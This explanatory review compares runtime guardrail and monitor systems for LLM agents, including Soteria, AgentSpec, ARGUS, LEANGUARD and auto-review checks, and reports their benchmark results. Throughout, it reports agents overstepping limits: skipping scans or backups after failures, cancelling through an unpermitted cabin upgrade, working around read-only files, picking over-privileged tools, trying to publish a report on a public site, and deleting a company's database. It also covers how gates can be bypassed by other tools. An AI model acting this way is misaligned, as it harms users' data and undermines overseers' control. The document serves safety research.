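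He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unprotected agent and three existing systems. One of these systems, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, has a language model judge each proposed call. In this test, the judge was the same model as the agent, which is a weakness if the two make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested two copies of a model working one after the other. Both copies failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

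*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run a predefined action, which is an approved fallback. With these rules, a household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%.

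The third system, from *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), separates hard rules from soft ones. An agent may break a soft rule if it corrects itself within a set number of steps, and the contract can specify the corrective actions. Some soft rules may have no corrective actions specified, which is a gap in coverage. Recovery always worked for the strongest models but only 17% of the time for the weakest.

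*ContrAgent*, a supervisor that was not part of the comparison, attaches the fallback to the rule. Each contract specifies whether a blocked call is refused, redirected to a safe alternative or passed to a person, according to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026). Soteria's rules contain no such instruction, so the executor has to find the alternative in the plan.

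The comparison may understate what AgentSpec can do. In the set-up He and colleagues describe, AgentSpec only blocked calls that broke a rule. It might have done better with predefined actions written for the airline.

### Results on 207 tasks

The tests covered 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs that involve files, documents and the command line. In the airline and retail tasks, a language model played the customer. Four models served as the agent: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A task counted as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule.

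| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, counting all finished tasks | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Unprotected, success | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Best of the three existing systems, success | 56.0% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| Soteria, success | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no rule violations with any model. The test counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the result confirms that the monitor works but doesn't measure harm outside those rules.

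The increase in finished tasks is more surprising. On the airline tasks, Opus finished 44 of 50 with Soteria and 32 without protection, so the restriction did not make it less capable there. On many retail tasks, the unprotected agent gathered the right information but did not act on it. It made the necessary change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a person. In one of these, it made eleven lookups for a simple exchange and then gave up. With Soteria, the same model completed the exchange in eleven calls because the plan specified which change to make and when.

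However, the unprotected agent was probably weaker than it had to be, because He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 without Soteria scored 91.89% on the retail tasks in Anthropic's test, compared with 53.5% in this one. The set-ups may differ in other ways, and Anthropic did not count violations of these 33 retail rules. Still, letting the model think longer may increase the number of finished tasks about as much as Soteria does, although it can't guarantee that the agent obeys the rules.

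The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing the planner only three retries to save money. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, compared with 60.0% and 50.0% in the single run with eight retries. The evidence that Soteria finishes more tasks than AgentSpec with this model is therefore weak. The difference in violations is clearer, since AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run and Soteria had none.

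### How much the sub-plans help

The library makes plans easier to verify. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the prover fully verified 65 of 68 plans when the planner could use sub-plans and 38 of 60 when it had to write every step itself. With sub-plans, the share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%, and the median plan length fell from 11 steps to 8. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to fix than the rule violations that often forced the planner to redesign its plan when it had no sub-plans.

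It is less clear that the library helps the agent finish its work. He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time and ran the airline tasks after each addition.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Prover added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
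| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

With the sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on two more of the 50 tasks and Gemini on three more, which could easily be chance. Adding the monitor gave another five successes with GPT-5.4-mini and twelve with Gemini. Without the monitor, the agents kept breaking rules even though most of their plans were proved, because nothing made them follow the plans. The experiment didn't test the monitor without the sub-plans, so it can't show how much the library adds to the finished system.

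### Money, lost tasks and rule writing

Soteria writes a new plan after every customer message, which is expensive. With Opus, planning cost about 1.9 cents per message, and carrying out the plan cost about 1.0 cent. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria saved money on them because the agent wasted fewer steps. The cost per success is the cost per task divided by the success rate.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
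|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task, unprotected | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task, Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |
| Cost per success, unprotected | $0.61 | $0.80 | $8.36 |
| Cost per success, Soteria | $0.90 | $0.71 | $2.32 |

Planning made each airline task 2.5 times as expensive. The extra 48 cents per request is probably small for an airline compared with the cost of a wrongly cancelled trip or a call to a human agent.

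On Toolathlon, Soteria did reduce the number of tasks Opus finished, from 13 of 43 to eight. Only five of the original 13 were finished without a violation. Opus broke at least one rule in 19 tasks when it ran without Soteria, so preventing those violations meant finishing five fewer tasks. By the first section's formula, that is worthwhile if a run with a violation does more harm than losing about a quarter of a finished task (5 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.26).

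Many of these violations may not have been serious. The most common kind on Toolathlon was writing a file without first checking what was there or reading the file back afterwards. In one task, an unprotected agent running on Gemini fetched some experiment results and wrote the best one to a file. It needed only two calls and broke three rules. Without the checks, the agent could have overwritten something important in an existing file, but if the folder was empty, the checks would have made no difference.

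People also have to prepare the rules. There were 24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon, and each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's drafts. That is little work for a company that handles thousands of similar requests. But He and colleagues also fixed wrong rules and added missing ones while they audited the test results. The final rules may therefore suit these tasks better than new ones, and a company may discover mistakes in its own rules only after an agent has acted on them.

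### Gaps in the published rules

The rules still differ from the policy in some ways. The airline's compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount for either problem. A family of four on a delayed flight is owed $200, but the monitor would let the agent send them $400.

Another gap concerns upgrades. In one test, an unprotected agent running on GPT-5.4-mini moved a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full marks for this, but He and colleagues count it as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their monitor would have stopped this run because the agent had not checked for flown flights. However, the published rules let the agent change cabins and cancel business-class reservations, so an agent that upgraded the customer, looked up the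 reservation again and checked for flown flights could apparently still cancel. Anthropic left the airline tasks out of its results for Opus 4.6 because nobody had yet fixed known loopholes in the benchmark's policy.

The strict mode would not close either gap, because the prover uses the same rules as the monitor and would approve a plan containing the upgrade. Somebody has to notice the loophole and write another rule to prevent the upgrade.

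### RunAgent's unchecked fallback

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) handles repeated failure differently. It carries out plans written in ordinary language, with a few keywords such as IF and GOTO to control the order of steps. A language model derives constraints from the task, and further model calls check the result of each step against them. If a step fails, RunAgent tries again with a description of the error.

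After a step fails a set number of times, a fallback model performs it however it can, and RunAgent moves on without checking the result. RunAgent adds the answer to the record that later steps rely on, as it does with answers that passed. This keeps the plan moving, but the steps that go unchecked are the ones that have already failed several times. In Soteria, the monitor still checks each call when the executor runs out of branches and improvises.

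RunAgent's approach is reasonable for the mathematics questions and planning puzzles it was tested on. With GPT-4o, it solved 81.1% of the calendar-scheduling problems, compared with 58.3% for the model alone and 75.4% for RunAgent without constraint checks. An unchecked guess at a meeting time may be right, and a wrong guess is no worse than stopping, because the agent fails the puzzle either way. But in PocketOS's staging environment, an unchecked attempt at the step that kept failing could have deleted the database.

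## ARGUS, which checks improvised recoveries instead of listing approved ones

An agent with a closed library of fallback procedures has to give up when none of them fits the failure. ARGUS, a system built by Ma and colleagues, instead lets the agent improvise a recovery, but uses software to enforce the conditions that any recovery has to meet.

One example in the paper is an agent that has to scan a report for sensitive information, check that the upload is authorised, and then send the report to an outside service. If the scanner is down, an unrestricted agent might switch to an upload tool that doesn't require a scan and send any sensitive information along with the report. A closed library would need an entry for a broken scanner, but ARGUS doesn't, because its rule that a file must be scanned before upload applies to every route. The agent can still use a second scanner or wait for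 the first one to work again.

Most agent software has nothing like this. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), recovery is currently left to the application that runs the agent. Google's agent toolkit can retry a failed tool up to three times with some guidance, and OpenAI's turns the error into a message to the model. Both features help the agent continue, but neither by itself puts any condition on the next attempt.

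### Dropped protections in 756 runs

Ma and colleagues first measured how often agents lose a protection when nothing enforces it. They gave seven models twelve types of task, which involved changing files, uploading them or querying a database. Each type required a protective step, such as a backup, a scan or an access check. They ran the agents with no injected failures, with random failures, and with failures aimed at the protective service. They judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries, not by the agent's own report.

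| | No failure | Random failures | Targeted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Runs without the protection | 84 (33.5%) | 92 (37.2%) | 123 (49.4%) |
| Agent dropped it after a failure | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |
| Remainder | 84 (33.5%) | 83 (33.6%) | 82 (32.9%) |

The last row is the second row minus the third. About a third of the runs lacked the protection regardless of what the researchers did to the service, so failures explain only part of the problem. A fallback library that takes effect after a trigger would not help those runs, because nothing has failed. The gap between random and targeted failures partly reflects how often the agents encountered each kind.

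Of the 50 runs in which an agent dropped the protection after a failure, 39 still finished the task. A company that counted only finished tasks would record those 39 as successes.

The results differed by model. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a failure, but it worked without one from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted failures. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted failures. For Qwen Plus, targeted failures raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points.

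A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, varied the failure itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern. Clearer error messages made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure and in 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. They always dropped it in a new response generated after the failure message arrived, never in a call they had already queued. A trigger that only informs the agent of a failure would therefore not have been enough to prevent this.

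### Other measured rates of unsafe recovery

Three other groups measured different kinds of unsafe recovery in 2026. Chen and colleagues counted requests, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, that came when only outside help could clear the fault. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models six tools per task, all of which could do the job. Three of the tools had more power than the job needed, and the three safer ones sometimes failed temporarily. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had agents continue real coding sessions in which the next change was to a read-only file. A second model played the user and supplied the tool results.

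| Study | What counted as unsafe | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Dropping a protection after a targeted failure | 16.5% across seven models |
| Chen and colleagues | An unsafe request while blocked | 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Yang and colleagues | Using a more powerful tool before trying every safer one | 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
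| Lim and Neo, no written rule | Working around the read-only setting | 87–94% for three models |
| Lim and Neo, written rule | The same | 13% for Kimi K3, 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro |

These rates are not comparable, because the actions differ so much in severity. Many developers would be glad if an agent cleared a stray read-only setting, and a model that judged Lim and Neo's runs without the rule scored them below 2 on average on a ten-point scale of overreach. The effect of the written rule is more informative. Two of the models stopped using the workaround completely once the project's instructions prohibited it, although nothing enforced the prohibition.

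Tool failures seem to matter most for models that are otherwise careful. GPT-5.2 used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 53 of Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios, but it chose that tool first in only five. It had already tried one safer tool in 13 scenarios and two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios with each tool's power stated in its description. This cut the unnecessary choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed them until the standard tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool helped more.

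More reasoning doesn't clearly help either. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that the reasoning versions of models recovered no more often than the ordinary versions. They changed their next action more often but treated fewer results as problems.

### How ARGUS checks a recovery

People first write the conditions for each sensitive operation. When the agent proposes an action *a* in state *s*, ARGUS looks up the conditions *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) that the written contract *P* attaches to it. It then compares them with the evidence *E* collected so far and lists those still outstanding:

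*U* = {*o* ∈ *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) : ¬Valid(*o*, *E*, *s*)}.

For the report, *O* contains a scan and an authorisation. If the agent has obtained the authorisation but the scanner has failed, *U* contains only the scan. ARGUS keeps the authorisation on record and blocks the upload until *U* is empty.

ARGUS accepts evidence only for the exact thing it was collected for. A scan applies to one file path, one destination and one version of the contents. ARGUS identifies the version by a digest, a short code computed from the file. If the agent deletes a paragraph after the scan, the digest changes and the agent has to scan the file again. If the agent calls the scanner but the scan doesn't finish, the call doesn't count as evidence.

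The agent can also submit a whole recovery plan for a trial run. ARGUS copies the relevant files and records and runs the plan on the copies, checking each step's conditions before running it. It would accept a plan that uses a second scanner and then uploads, but reject one that uploads before scanning. Similarly, a plan that backs up a file after changing it uses the same tools as one that backs it up first, and both leave a backup, but only the second preserves the original. ARGUS tests database queries on an empty database, so the trial never touches real data.

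When a plan passes, ARGUS gives it a single-use identifier tied to the state in which the plan was tested. When the agent runs the plan, ARGUS compares that state with the current one and checks the conditions again before each real effect. Calls outside a plan go through the same check, so the agent can't avoid it by switching tools. ARGUS doesn't keep an earlier safe plan in reserve, as Black-Box Simplex does, or supply verified sub-plans, as Soteria does. After a rejection, the agent has to come up with another plan or stop.

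### What guidance adds to a refusal

Ma and colleagues then ran four models 864 times in three set-ups. The first had no enforcement, the second blocked unprotected actions with a generic message, and the third also guided the agent towards valid alternatives. In half the runs, the protective service failed the first three times the agent called it.

All 97 losses of protection happened without enforcement. As with Soteria, this shows only that the gate enforces its own conditions, so the number of finished tasks is better evidence about the design. When the service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash finished 28 of 36 with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. The improvement is statistically clear for Flash, but the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's improvement reaches zero.

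The other two models gained less from guidance. Without enforcement, DeepSeek V4 Pro finished all 36 tasks but kept the protection in only 19. With blocking alone, it still finished nearly all of them. Qwen Plus improved slightly with guidance.

All three set-ups offered the same tools, including those needed for a valid recovery, but the blocked agents often didn't find the alternatives available to them. In one database task, the access check came back incomplete. The unrestricted agent ran the query anyway, the blocked agent left the task unfinished, and the guided agent finished safely by using an equivalent check and a restricted view of the data. A prepared fallback can therefore help even an agent that already has every tool it needs, because the agent doesn't have to find the alternative itself.

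The trial runs probably contributed less. ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them. Ma and colleagues credit the enforced conditions and the guidance more than the plan checks, though they don't report how many of the extra finished tasks involved a plan.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. The software blocked forbidden calls and either gave no reason or named the broken rule and added a hint. With reasons, the agents later completed 48 of 526 blocked actions properly, compared with 34 of 620 without. Overall task success was 70.9% with reasons and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller effect makes sense because the policy ruled out some of the blocked actions entirely, so no hint could make them acceptable.

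Sankar and colleagues also had a program search for a permitted version of each blocked call. Of 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, the program found a provably acceptable correction for 88, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran only after the tests, so nobody knows how much it would have helped the agents.

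Enforcement can even help agents finish more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a rule-breaking action may silently corrupt a record and make the task impossible to complete, so blocking it keeps the task recoverable.

None of this helps an agent that has no valid route. If the only scanner stays down, an agent under ARGUS has to stop, just like one with an empty library. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts stopping and reporting the failure as the correct response when a necessary tool fails and has no safe substitute. Lacking a valid route can greatly reduce how many tasks agents complete. In another test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents no permission to change anything and no way to obtain it, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where the tasks rarely required changes, it stayed at about 75%.

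### Listed procedures or enforced conditions

Unlike a closed library, enforced conditions let an agent try to recover from failures that nobody anticipated, but they don't prevent harms that nobody anticipated. Whether they are the better choice depends on how many harms they do prevent. In the first section's invented example, an improvising agent finished 170 of 200 blocked tasks and caused 10 serious harms, while an agent limited to a closed library finished 108 and caused 2. Suppose that the improvising agent finishes 160 tasks under enforced conditions. If the conditions prevent eight of the ten harms, the agent causes as many harms as it would with the library and finishes 52 more tasks. If they prevent only five, it causes three more harms than with the library, so the library is better if one harm is worse than losing about 17 tasks (52 ÷ 3).

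Conditions are usually quicker to audit than a library because there are fewer of them. If any of ten services can fail during any of eight sensitive operations, a library may need up to 80 entries, but the conditions only need to cover the eight operations. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules, in 583 lines of code, to cover 43 tools for retail, airline and telecoms work. Ma and colleagues extended ARGUS to payments by writing only a new adapter, the code that connects the conditions to a particular kind of system.

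But unlike a procedure, a set of conditions doesn't show what the agent will do, only what it can't do. The rule about scanning doesn't determine whether the agent may wait an hour, split the report in two or send it to a scanner run by another company. If any of these would be unacceptable, somebody has to anticipate it and add a condition. The auditor also has to confirm that the adapters report the facts correctly and that no tool bypasses the gate. A closed library also depends on enforcement software, but the auditor can read each permitted sequence from beginning to end.

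Written conditions can also be wrong. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns company policies into automatic checks, warns that an enforcement layer without judgement will carry out a policy's defects "exactly as written". Approved procedures have the same weakness, although an error in one affects only the failures it handles.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

A closed library blocks any action outside its approved procedures, so it can prevent harms its authors didn't foresee, unless an approved procedure causes them. Enforced conditions lack this protection, as do Soteria's published rules, which would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

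ARGUS itself had a gap of this kind. Its original version checked that an authorisation existed but not whether it was still in force. Using scripted cases without a language model, Ma and colleagues tested seven ways in which an authorisation could lapse or become uncertain, such as expiry or a change of policy. The original version let through all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. A version that checked the current authorisation rejected all 112 and still allowed the valid recoveries.

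Lim and Neo's results suggest that models don't reliably fill such gaps. Without a written rule, all three models usually treated the read-only setting as an obstacle. So if nobody writes a condition down, the software may not enforce it and the model may not follow it either.

Sankar and colleagues had a language model compare the agents' actions with the full policy to look for harms that the rules didn't cover. Their software ran no forbidden calls, but the model still flagged 5.6–6.5% of the conversations, compared with 9.7% without the software. Some of these involved requirements that nobody had turned into rules. Others were the model's mistakes, such as flagging roaming that the customer was entitled to, so the true rate of missed violations is probably lower.

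A model can also judge each action as the agent works. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a check in Anthropic's coding agent. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and asked the user what to do. It can recognise a bad destination without a rule for every website, but it also makes mistakes. In a coding study where Anthropic swapped dangerous commands into permission prompts, the check caught 89% of them.

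The 1,053 people in that study caught only 13.6%. This is a problem for designs that ask a person as a last resort, including Anthropic's, which returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People may be more careful when the agent asks rarely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

Cursor, the company whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's data, now has a similar check. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check gives a reason for each block so that the agent can look for a safer route. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions it misses.

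### Older models and tools outside the gate

Ma and colleagues tested several older models, including GPT-4o mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025. Newer models might drop fewer protections, although GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 still made some unsafe recoveries. The tasks also ran in a small test environment with local files, databases and a simulated payment ledger. Each of the twelve task types stated the required protection explicitly, which real instructions often don't.

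The most important limit is that ARGUS protects only operations that pass through its gate. It doesn't automatically cover other tools, direct changes to outside systems, or transactions spread across several computers. A coding agent with an open command line could still send the unscanned report by another route. Sankar and colleagues' software avoids this by blocking any tool whose effects it can't determine, including general shell commands. These made up 13% of the calls it stopped in tests with malicious instructions. The same rule would block much of a coding agent's ordinary work, which it does through the command line.
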